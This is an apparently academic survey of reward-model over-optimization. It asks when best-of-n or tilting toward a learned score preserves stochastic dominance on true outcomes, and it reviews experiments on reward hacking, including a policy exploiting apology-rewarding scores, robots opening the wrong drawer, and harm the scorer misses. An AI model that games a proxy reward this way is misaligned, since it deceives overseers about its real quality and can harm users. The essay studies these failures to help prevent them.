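A developer does not need to worry about stability in two cases. The first is when the score puts outputs in the right order, meaning that whenever one output scores at least as high as another, its true value is at least as high too. V is then a non-decreasing function of U, and the function is the same for every policy, so dominance on U implies dominance on V.

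Dominance on the score carries over to true outcomes if the score ranks outputs correctly, whatever its scale. The difference between a mediocre and an excellent answer could be only a thousandth of a point. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* assumes that the score equals the true probability that an output is acceptable, and proves that exact tilting then improves the expected value of every non-decreasing objective. A correct ranking would have been enough for that conclusion.

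If a checker gives every program that passes its tests the same score, a new policy could pass more often while its passing programs became worse, and the scores would reflect only the higher pass rate. The condition above rules this out because it requires outputs with equal scores to have equal values.

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that uses only users' rankings of outputs. The method aims to improve a policy for several users with different tastes, without estimating anyone's reward function. In the paper's definition, a new policy dominates an initial policy for a given user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. This is the utility definition of dominance, applied to the order given by the user's ranking.

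The method, SDPO, uses the fact that moving probability from output y to output y′ preserves dominance for every user if every user ranks y′ at least as high as y. SDPO samples a set of outputs, goes through the users in random order, and moves probability to each user's favorite only from outputs that every user ranks lower. It then trains the policy toward the resulting distribution.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two simulated rankers both preferred shorter paths, but one was indifferent to certain gray regions and the other preferred paths that avoided them. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both sets of preferences. The researchers compared SDPO with a method trained on a weighted mix of the two rankers' true rewards and with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which used the rankers'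 pairwise preferences. To measure dominance, they drew 100 paths from each policy and counted how many could form one-to-one pairs in which the ranker preferred the new policy's path.

| Method | Reward change, ranker 1 | Reward change, ranker 2 | Dominance, ranker 1 | Dominance, ranker 2 | Win rate, ranker 1 | Win rate, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-reward mix | +0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% | 78.7% | 36.2% |
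| SPO | +1.80 | −0.22 | 100% | 41.0% | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | 100% | 98.8% | 69.2% | 72.1% |

Reward changes are measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. Only SDPO improved results for both rankers, but its gain for ranker 1 was much smaller than SPO's. SDPO's win rate, the chance that a random new path beats a random old one, was only about 70% even where dominance was complete. Dominance compares outputs by rank, so a modest shift of the whole distribution can satisfy it even when the old path still beats the new one in many random pairs.

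The experiment supports the claim that dominance requires only a ranking. It does not test what happens when the ranking is wrong, because the rankers were programs that ranked paths by their true rewards. If human rankers overlooked a subtle error, or a reward model replaced them, the guarantee would apply to the ranking the method received, but not necessarily to the true outcomes.

Ordering most outputs correctly is not enough for dominance on the score to carry over to V. In the example with one exploit in a hundred, the score orders about 98% of random pairs of reference outputs correctly, which would be an outstanding result for a reward model. But all of the mistakes involve the same 1% of outputs, and even best-of-2 breaks dominance on V.

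### Errors with a known limit

The other safe case allows wrong rankings but limits the size of the errors. Suppose that |U − V| ≤ ε for every output that either policy can produce. No output's value is then more than ε below its score, so the new policy's value quantiles are at most ε below its score quantiles. In the same way, the reference policy's value quantiles are at most ε above its score quantiles. Writing Q^V and Q^U for the quantiles of value and score, and using score dominance in the middle step, we get

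Q^V_new(q) ≥ Q^U_new(q) − ε ≥ Q^U_ref(q) − ε ≥ Q^V_ref(q) − 2ε.

With an ordinary certificate, no quantile of the true outcome V can be more than 2ε lower under the new policy than under the reference policy. If the new policy's score quantiles exceed the reference policy's by at least 2ε everywhere, the new policy also dominates on V. The reward model's arbitrary zero doesn't affect these results, because a constant added to every score cancels in the comparison.

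The limit of 2ε cannot be tightened. Suppose the reference policy always produces an output worth 1, the new policy always produces one worth 1 − 2ε, and the model scores both at 1 − ε, an error of ε in each case. The certificate holds because the scores are equal, but the true outcome is 2ε lower at every quantile.

Best-of-n and tilting usually can't deliver a margin at *every* quantile. Neither can return an output that scores higher than anything the reference policy could write, so if the score has an attainable maximum, the margin shrinks to zero at the top. But the argument also works for one quantile at a time. If reference scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.05, best-of-4 has the required margin of 0.1 from about the 0.01st percentile up to the 86th, which would cover nearly everything a cautious developer worries about.

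Establishing ε is difficult. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* notes that developers estimate reward models from finite preference data. Held-out tests on such data measure the average error over a sample of outputs, but the bound concerns the largest error over all the texts a policy might produce, including kinds no annotator has seen. The largest error can be much greater than the average. In the simple model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, the score's mean squared error was 0.004 and its largest error was 2.

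Preference data also give little information about the size of large score differences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 10 points means that annotators choose the lower-scoring response about 45 times in a million, and a difference of 20 points means about twice in a billion. In either case, a thousand comparisons would almost certainly show annotators choosing the higher-scoring response every time. A model could therefore be wrong by 10 points about such a pair and still fit the data.

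Developers can force a bound ε on the reward model's error by clipping scores and true values to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Without further evidence, the guaranteed ε is then 1, so the required margin of 2ε is 2, which is larger than the whole range. Getting a useful bound would require some reason to think that the reward model cannot be badly wrong anywhere.

### Dominance created by noise

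Independent scoring noise can create dominance on U where there is none on V, as with the gamble of winning 12 or losing 10, and the noise need not be enormous. Suppose the reference policy always produces an outcome of 0, and the new policy produces 3 or −1 with equal probability. Neither dominates the other. Now suppose scoring adds independent noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 2, which is symmetric and has thicker tails than the normal. The shares of scores at or below various thresholds are as follows.

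| Threshold | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| −1 | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 71.6% |
| 6 | 97.5% | 93.7% |

The new policy has the smaller share at every threshold, including those not in the table, so its scores dominate the reference policy's. Yet half of its outcomes are worse than any the reference policy produces. Below −1, the ratio of the new policy's share to the reference policy's is constant at (e^(−3/2) + e^(1/2))/2, or about 0.94. With noise of scale 1, the ratio would be 1.38 and dominance would fail. Dominance requires a scale of at least about 1.64, so in this example a noisier score makes the certificate easier to obtain.

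Pomatto and colleagues explain why this is possible. The difference between two means equals the total area between the two cumulative distribution functions, counting area as negative where the option with the higher mean is worse. In the example, the area is 1.5 between 0 and 3, where the new policy is better, and −0.5 between −1 and 0, where it is worse. Noise replaces the gap at each point with a weighted average of the gaps around it. If the noise is spread widely enough, every average includes both regions, and the positive area outweighs the negative one. They also point out that once dominance holds, adding more independent noise can't undo it.

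The noise needs thick tails to produce dominance at every threshold, and Pomatto and colleagues prove that normal noise alone is not enough. This limit offers little protection in practice. If scoring added normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, dominance in the example would fail only for thresholds below about −60. Fewer than one score in a billion falls that low, so no sample of realistic size would reveal the violation.

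The transfer argument's stability condition fails here. At any given score, the reference policy's output is worth 0 and the new policy's is worth 3 or −1, so neither best-of-n nor tilting could have produced the new policy from this reference policy. When a policy does come from selection, error that is independent of true value does not prevent dominance from carrying over. Suppose that U = V + E and that, among the reference policy's outputs for a prompt, the error E has the same distribution at every level of V. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of true value v by the average of w(v + E). Because w never falls as the score rises, this average never falls as v rises, and dominance on V follows however large the errors are. The gain may be tiny, but no quantile of V gets worse. The same holds for tilting if the average is finite.

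So when best-of-n fails to dominate on V, the model must overrate some kinds of poor output more than it overrates good ones, since errors unrelated to true value cannot cause the failure. Learned reward models can easily have errors of this kind. A standard reward model is a fixed function, so it gives the same text the same score each time. If it overrates a confident but false answer, scoring the answer a hundred times and averaging will not reduce the error, whereas independent noise would mostly cancel. It will probably overrate similar answers as well, so a policy that learns the style will keep getting inflated scores.

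The noise in Pomatto and colleagues' theorem also has the same distribution for both options, and nobody's choices can change it. A reward model's error depends on which outputs it scores, and optimization changes those outputs. When the noise is independent and has a finite mean, dominance on the score still guarantees that the average of V is no lower. With a reward model, even a fixed one, that average can fall, as it did under strong tilting in the three-output example.

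## What experiments show about true reward as the proxy score rises

The premises of the transfer argument can fail, but we can't tell how often from the argument alone. Experiments could help answer this by comparing the full distribution of true outcomes before and after optimization. Almost all of them report only the average, so their usefulness depends on how much we can infer about dominance from an average.

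### Reading an average as evidence about dominance

A policy that dominates the reference policy on true reward V must have an average V at least as high. So if the optimized policy's average is lower, dominance has failed, unless the difference is due to sampling error. A higher average doesn't show that dominance holds. In the example with one exploit in a hundred, dominance failed at n = 2, but the average stayed above its reference level until n = 69.

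In many experiments, average true reward rises, peaks and starts to fall, but is still higher at the end than at the start. The more heavily optimized policy then cannot dominate the policy at the peak, but both may still dominate the reference policy. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which the score equals true reward plus an independent error with very thick tails. Extreme scores then mostly reflect extreme errors, and the average true reward under best-of-n falls back to the reference level as n grows. In simulations with the four thickest-tailed errors, the average peaked and fell before n = 512. Best-of-n still dominates the reference policy on V at every n, because it continues to favor better outputs when the errors are independent.

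Average true reward can fall below the reference level only if the proxy's errors depend on true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can cause this drop when their spread is largest among poor outputs. In one simulated configuration where average true reward declined, the proxy score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

When outcomes take only two values, such as right and wrong, the share of right answers determines the whole distribution, so an average at least as high is equivalent to dominance. In experiments on math problems, average accuracy therefore shows whether dominance holds, whereas with graded rewards a higher average can occur without dominance.

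### The gold-model experiments

Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and also scored the results with the gold model.

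As optimization grew stronger, the average gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and setting the initial policy's average gold score to 0, they fitted

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α determines the early gain in true reward and β the later loss. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

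Because the initial policy scores 0, the formulas also predict when the average returns to the reference level. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the return at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the return comes at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. (The two KL figures are not comparable, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for a similar improvement.)

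Under best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so quadrupling it takes far more draws. If the gold score peaks at n = 100, the formula puts its return to the reference level, at four times the KL, at about n = 5 million. An experiment that stops at n = 60,000 would reach that return only if the score peaked at n = 32 or earlier. A visible decline in the gold score can therefore fall far short of proving that dominance over the reference policy has failed.

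Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise in the proxy could not have caused the decline, because with such noise the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

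The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference data. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Collecting new labels on the latest policy's outputs and retraining the proxy should reduce over-optimization, because the proxy then learns from the outputs it will score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, and pooling the preference data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round under every design they tried.

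These experiments measure a gold score instead of V, the quantity a developer cares about, which probably makes their results optimistic. The proxy and the gold model are both language models, so they may share mistakes that people would not make. Gao and colleagues also note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when labelers choose an answer that only appears good.

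### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}.

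The formula comes from a simple model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term reflects how little a policy can gain if it stays close to the reference policy. The M term reflects how much a policy can learn from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit any given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so their expected reward is only average. At most, a policy can pick the best of the 2pM responses, and the largest of m independent normal values exceeds their mean by about σ√(2 log m).

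Aouad and colleagues conclude that the optimization budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Because this growth is logarithmic, doubling the dataset adds only 0.69 to the budget. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the budget and raises the achievable gain by 40%.

The theory is less precise about the budget. The researchers can construct a policy that keeps improving until K reaches about log(p√(2M)), roughly half the upper limit. For M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, this value is 6.7 and the upper limit is 13.3. In best-of-n sampling, these correspond to about 2,100 and 1.6 million draws.

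Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then took the highest average gold score it reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. With noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (99.0% against 99.2%), but √M explained only 80% and M only 57%. When the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them, √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation.

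The law gives the most a policy can gain and does not predict the decline. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, so too much optimization stops helping but does not reduce true reward. Actual proxies overrate some kinds of response, and average true reward can fall even within the recommended budget. The experiments also measure only the peak average, so they do not show whether the policy at the peak stochastically dominates the reference policy.

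### When wrong answers win the top score

Best-of-n answers a problem correctly only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this fact to explain the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues listed. At n = 2, accuracy improves if a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one. At very large n, accuracy depends only on the extreme upper tails of the two groups' scores. When both groups' scores are normally distributed, the means determine whether accuracy rises or falls at first, and the standard deviations determine which way it eventually goes as n grows.

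| Higher mean score | Larger spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0% |

The third row is the one they call reward hacking. To estimate when accuracy turns over, they use the approximation that the largest of n normal scores is near μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for correct answers (c) and incorrect, or wrong, answers (w) gives

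n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.5, n* = e² ≈ 7.4. Halving the spread gap to 0.25 raises n* to about 3,000, so small errors in measuring the spreads change n* greatly.

The formula gives the n at which the two maxima cross, which differs from both the best n and the n at which accuracy returns to its starting level. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Accuracy then peaks at about 65% near n = 5 and drops below its original 50% at around n = 60. Because there are only two outcomes, best-of-n dominates on V from n = 2 until about n = 60, even though accuracy is falling over most of that range. The monotonicity that the transfer argument requires fails here, since 69% of answers that score 2 are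 correct but only 37% of those that score 4 are.

Yano and colleagues tested how often this happens with real reward models, using 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model and 10,000 answers for each. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger spread, which is the condition for reward hacking. But the condition concerns unlimited n, and the turnover can occur at an n too large to reach in practice. Putting their average figures into the formula gives a turnover near 20 for one reward model on grade-school math, and a number with dozens of digits for another on harder problems. The normal distribution is also a rough approximation, and for one reward model it passed a goodness-of-fit test for 47% of the sets of correct answers but only 5% of the sets of incorrect ones.

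In their experiments with one reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192, but accuracy on the problems they classed as reward hacking fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Best-of-8,192 therefore dominates best-of-32 over all problems, even though it is much worse on this subset. They also tested a rule that estimates the turnover from the scores alone and stops sampling there. It raised accuracy on the subset to 7.9% at the largest budget and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

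Other evidence is mixed on how common declines are. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) compares true and proxy reward for n up to 1,024 and reports that best-of-n consistently leads to reward hacking at large n. Gui and colleagues found few declines, all in code generation, among 65 combinations of task and reward model. They had only 32 responses per prompt, which probably explains part of the difference.

In a second test, they generated 256 answers per math problem and used four reward models. Accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any reward model that saw both the question and the answer. When one of the models saw only the answer, accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. They also prove that a flaw confined to the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1,000, so a rising curve is no evidence about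 what happens at larger n.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Accuracy can hide a change in the kind of failure because it counts all failures alike. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The training reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the attempt, while the simulator recorded which drawer moved. They averaged the results over five training runs.

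| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Failed, and opened another drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% |

Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

These three shares are the complete distribution of outcomes, so whether the trained policy dominates the original depends only on how the two kinds of failure are ranked. The trained policy dominates if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than getting nowhere. If opening the wrong drawer is worse, as it might be for a robot that fetches medicines, dominance fails because the worst outcome has become nearly twice as common, even though the success rate has risen.

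The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that weak exponential tilting makes a kind of outcome more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average and successes 0.64. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most made little progress, so training made both more common. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% when the failure was a wrong drawer.

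Because the rule needs only the original policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that training with Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong block in one of three arrangements. Wrong-block failures rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. For the drawer task, they also ran the trained policies on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials, and successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

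Stronger optimization produced clearer failures. In a restricted version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the robot's policy. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Dominance on V fails however the failures are ranked, because success, the best outcome, became less common. Wrong-drawer failures increased in every run in this group. Across all the restricted experiments, there was a statistically clear increase in wrong-object failures in 11 of 29 settings.

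### The missing distributions

None of these studies reports the full distribution of a graded true reward both before and after optimization, and apparently no other published study does. Aouad and colleagues come close by plotting the gold scores of all 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, but only for the reference policy, before any selection. All four distributions have a longer tail on the low side.

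Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing average proxy and gold rewards misses the long tail, and they compare the reward distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The measure has no direction, so it cannot show which distribution is higher at a given quantile.

For best-of-n, researchers could make the missing comparison without generating new responses. If they have proxy and gold scores for a large pool of responses, they can use the proxy ranking to calculate how likely best-of-n is to select each response, and combine those probabilities with the gold scores to get every quantile of the selected response's gold score. Aouad and colleagues already have such a pool for 128 prompts. The resulting curves would show whether the lowest gold scores become more common while the average is still rising, which is where the examples suggest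 dominance fails first.

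## Whether requiring improvement at every quantile spreads scoring errors into the tails

One argument against requiring improvement at every quantile is that it would fill the tails with outputs that exploit scoring errors. A developer may want the requirement if the worst true outcomes are the first to become more common, because it seems to demand more of the low quantiles. But scores are least reliable for outputs the reference policy rarely produces, since the reward model has seen few of them, and a condition on every quantile puts pressure on those outputs. An optimizer meets any condition in the easiest way available, and exploiting a scoring error may be easier than producing a better output.

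There is good support for the premise that a policy can raise its proxy reward in easier ways than by improving its answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which earned inflated rewards, until training collapsed. Learning to apologize is presumably easier than learning to answer each question better.

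*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some scoring errors are harmless, or even helpful, when training adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward. It proposes measures of reward-model accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by how much it harms training. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

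The premises about rarity and pressure need more qualification.

### Rare outputs and unreliable scores

*Best-of-Tails* starts from the premise that scores in the upper tail systematically overestimate true quality. Gui and colleagues checked this against correctness labels in their 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each prompt, they compared the four highest-scoring of 32 responses with the average response. The top four were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all in code generation.

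Even those six cases are poor evidence that errors gather in the tail. Their reward models ranked pairs of programs correctly between 39% and 54% of the time, so they were near chance or worse over the whole range of scores. The top-scoring wrong programs were also ordinary. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to parse and to include a docstring.

Reliability also depended on which policy wrote the programs. For one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the top-scoring eighth of programs was correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the code, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. But an eighth is too large a group to show how well a reward model scores outputs that occur once in 10,000 draws.

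At the low end, answers can be rare and still be scored reliably. A well-behaved reference policy hardly ever writes an openly threatening answer, but developers can collect examples from other sources, and almost any reader would recognize one. If the scorer is most accurate on flagrant harm, pressure on the lowest scores removes that harm, as intended.

### What a dominance constraint adds

Requiring dominance alone doesn't force any change in the tails. Every policy weakly dominates itself, so a developer who required only dominance could return the reference policy unchanged. Adding the constraint to an objective can only rule policies out. With the usual objective, the average score minus a KL penalty, exact tilting already satisfies the constraint. The constraint therefore doesn't change the solution, and any exploits in the tilted policy's tails would be there without it.

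The constraint can shift optimization toward different outputs when it applies to a different score from the one being maximized. Suppose a developer maximizes a learned helpfulness score with β = 1 and requires that a learned cost get no worse at any quantile. Suppose also that the cost model detects one kind of harmful output but misses another.

| Output | Helpfulness | Learned cost | Reference | No constraint | With constraint |
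|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 90% | 60.3% | 76.1% |
| Detected harm | 2 | 1 | 5% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Missed harm | 1.5 | 0 | 5% | 15.0% | 18.9% |

The constraint holds detected harm at its reference share of 5%. The probability it removes goes to the other outputs in proportion to their existing probabilities, so missed harm rises from 15.0% to 18.9%. The constraint therefore increases exploitation, but total harm falls from 39.7% to 23.9%. It does more good than damage unless missed harm is over five times as bad as detected harm. The constrained policy is still harmful more than twice as often as the reference policy, even though it dominates the reference on learned cost.

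A constraint forces the policy to differ from the reference policy if the reference does not already meet it. For example, a developer might require each quantile to improve by some margin, or use the quantile-weighted constraints of Chittepu and colleagues to put extra weight on the tail quantiles. Whether the policy then changes for the better depends on which outputs the scorer gets wrong.

### Harm that the scorer misses

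Suppose 95% of the reference policy's outputs are acceptable and score 0.5. Another 4% are harmful and score 0 because the reward model detects the harm. The last 1% are just as harmful but score 1 because the reward model misses the harm. They might be fluent, confident answers with a dangerous error in the middle. Exponential tilting gives the following results.

| 1/β | Detected harm | Missed harm | True harm |
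|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% |

Detected harm falls at every step, so a developer who watches the lowest scores sees steady improvement. The average score of the worst-scoring 5% rises from 0.10 in the first row of the table to 0.45 in the last. True harm falls to a minimum of about 4.0% at 1/β = 1.39, then rises back to 5% at 1/β = 2.77. If every output is simply acceptable or harmful, the tilted policy dominates on V up to 1/β = 2.77 but not beyond it. If missed harm is worse than detected harm, perhaps because readers don't notice it either, dominance on V fails as soon as optimization begins.

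Missed harm is in the lowest tail of V but the highest tail of U, so requiring improvement at the bottom of the score has the opposite effect from requiring it at the top. Suppose the developer requires the share of outputs scoring 0 to fall from 4% to 1%. The policy that achieves this with the least KL divergence scales up all the other outputs by the same factor, about 1.03. This is a good policy here, because missed harm rises only from 1% to 1.03%, while true harm falls from 5% to 2.0%.

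If the developer instead requires the share scoring above 0.5 to rise from 1% to 5%, the policy has to produce more missed harm, because nothing else scores that high. True harm rises to 8.8% under the policy that meets the requirement with the smallest change.

A scorer that only accepts or rejects applies the first kind of pressure without the second. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works out how best-of-n behaves with such a scorer. Let p be the share of good outputs, a the chance that the scorer accepts a bad one, and b the chance that it rejects a good one. As n grows, the chance that best-of-n returns a good output approaches the scorer's *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are good:

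p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

In the example, the scorer accepts every good output and one harmful output in five, so p = 0.95, b = 0 and a = 0.2. The precision is 99.0%. Best-of-2 reduces true harm from 5% to 1.2%, and no larger n brings it below 1.04%. The formula for finite n also implies that more draws never increase true harm, provided the scorer accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. With only two true outcomes, best-of-n then dominates on V at every n.

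The accept-or-reject scorer misses the same 1% of outputs as the graded one, but it does less damage because it scores them no higher than acceptable outputs. A developer could get a similar effect from the graded score by capping it at 0.5 before optimizing. The developer would need to know roughly where "acceptable" lies on the scale, and would give up any attempt to turn acceptable answers into excellent ones.

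### Errors among the best outputs

Developers who do want excellent answers have to rely on the top of the scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimization comes mainly from errors there. In their model, the true quality of the reference policy's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy score is a function f of true quality that keeps the same even spread. Their theorem concerns exponential tilting and has two parts. The KL divergence depends only on β, whatever f is, and the average true quality is

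E[V] = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of outputs that score u. The factor e^(u/β) grows quickly with u when β is small, so the average then depends almost entirely on the outputs with the highest scores. Because quality is uniformly distributed, the formula also gives the win rate against the reference policy.

Assuming an even spread restricts little if only rank matters. Assuming that score is a one-to-one function of quality is stronger, because equally good outputs must then always get equal scores. The theorem doesn't cover the missed-harm example, where equally harmful outputs score 0 and 1.

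Zhang and colleagues use the formula to compare reward models that reverse the order of some outputs and rank the rest correctly. If a model reverses the order of the best outputs, the win rate looks acceptable at small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. If it ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses the other 90%, the win rate still approaches the ideal at moderate KL divergence. They conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it can tell high-quality outputs apart.

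The conclusion holds for average quality, but that is not enough to guarantee anything about the tails. Alongside the averages, the following table shows the share of the tilted policy's outputs that come from the reference policy's worst 5%. This share is calculated from the formula for the tilted policy.

| 1/β | KL divergence | Best 10% reversed: mean V | Best 10% reversed: from worst 5% | Worst 90% reversed: mean V | Worst 90% reversed: from worst 5% |
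|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.89 | under 0.1% | 0.64 | 14.5% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.92 | under 0.1% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| 40 | 2.69 | 0.92 | under 0.1% | 0.96 | 1.6% |

At 1/β = 20, tilting toward the reward model that reverses the order of the worst 90% of outputs raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.84, but it also makes outputs from the bottom 5% 1.7 times as common as before. The worst output gets a score of 0.9 and becomes 2.7 times as likely. Dominance on V fails at every strength up to about 1/β = 36, although dominance on U holds throughout.

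The model that reverses the best 10% shows the opposite pattern. It preserves dominance on V up to the same optimization strength, and beyond that dominance fails only because the best outputs become rarer. At 1/β = 40, outputs from the reference policy's best 1% make up 0.9% of the total. In the limit of strong optimization, reversing a top share c leaves a win rate of 1 − c, so the win rate collapses only if errors cover much more than the top tenth.

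Errors in scoring poor outputs therefore matter little to the average but a great deal to a guarantee about the low tail. A developer who followed the advice to concentrate on the top of the scale could improve the average while weakening that guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their advice in training. They scored responses with *rubrics*, lists of yes-or-no criteria that one language model writes for each prompt and another applies. To refine a rubric, they showed the writing model two strong responses and had it add criteria that distinguished them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model. On health prompts, the model won 21.7% of comparisons when trained with the initial rubrics and 34.4% when trained with rubrics refined on four diverse pairs of strong responses. In longer training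 runs, over-optimization began much later with the refined rubrics.

Their accuracy figures give some support to the premise that scores are less accurate at the top. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Refinement on four pairs of strong responses raised these figures to 68.9% and 49.2%. The researchers counted ties as errors, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance. Strong responses are probably also closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank even for a scorer that had seen many of them.

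The training results are win rates and average benchmark scores. They show that refinement made typical answers better, but not whether it made the worst answers rarer. A model could win more comparisons while producing dangerous answers more often, as the last two columns of the table illustrate.

### Scores with heavy tails

In *Chasing the Tail*, no score can exceed 1. Other research covers cases where a few outputs can have enormous scores. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as it does for many financial losses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and examine whether a KL penalty limits the damage from that error.

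They prove in Theorem 1 that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target there is a distribution whose average score exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small. They construct this distribution by scaling up the probability of all scores above a high threshold.

For example, suppose the chance that a reference score exceeds t is 1/t² for t above 1, so the average score is 2. One in a million outputs then scores above 1,000. Raising that share to 1%, while scaling down the probability of all other outputs evenly, increases the average score to about 22 at a KL divergence of only 0.08. With a threshold of a million, raising the share above it to one in 100,000 produces the same average at a KL divergence of 0.00015. As the threshold rises, the scores above it grow faster than the KL divergence needed to give them a fixed share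 of outputs.

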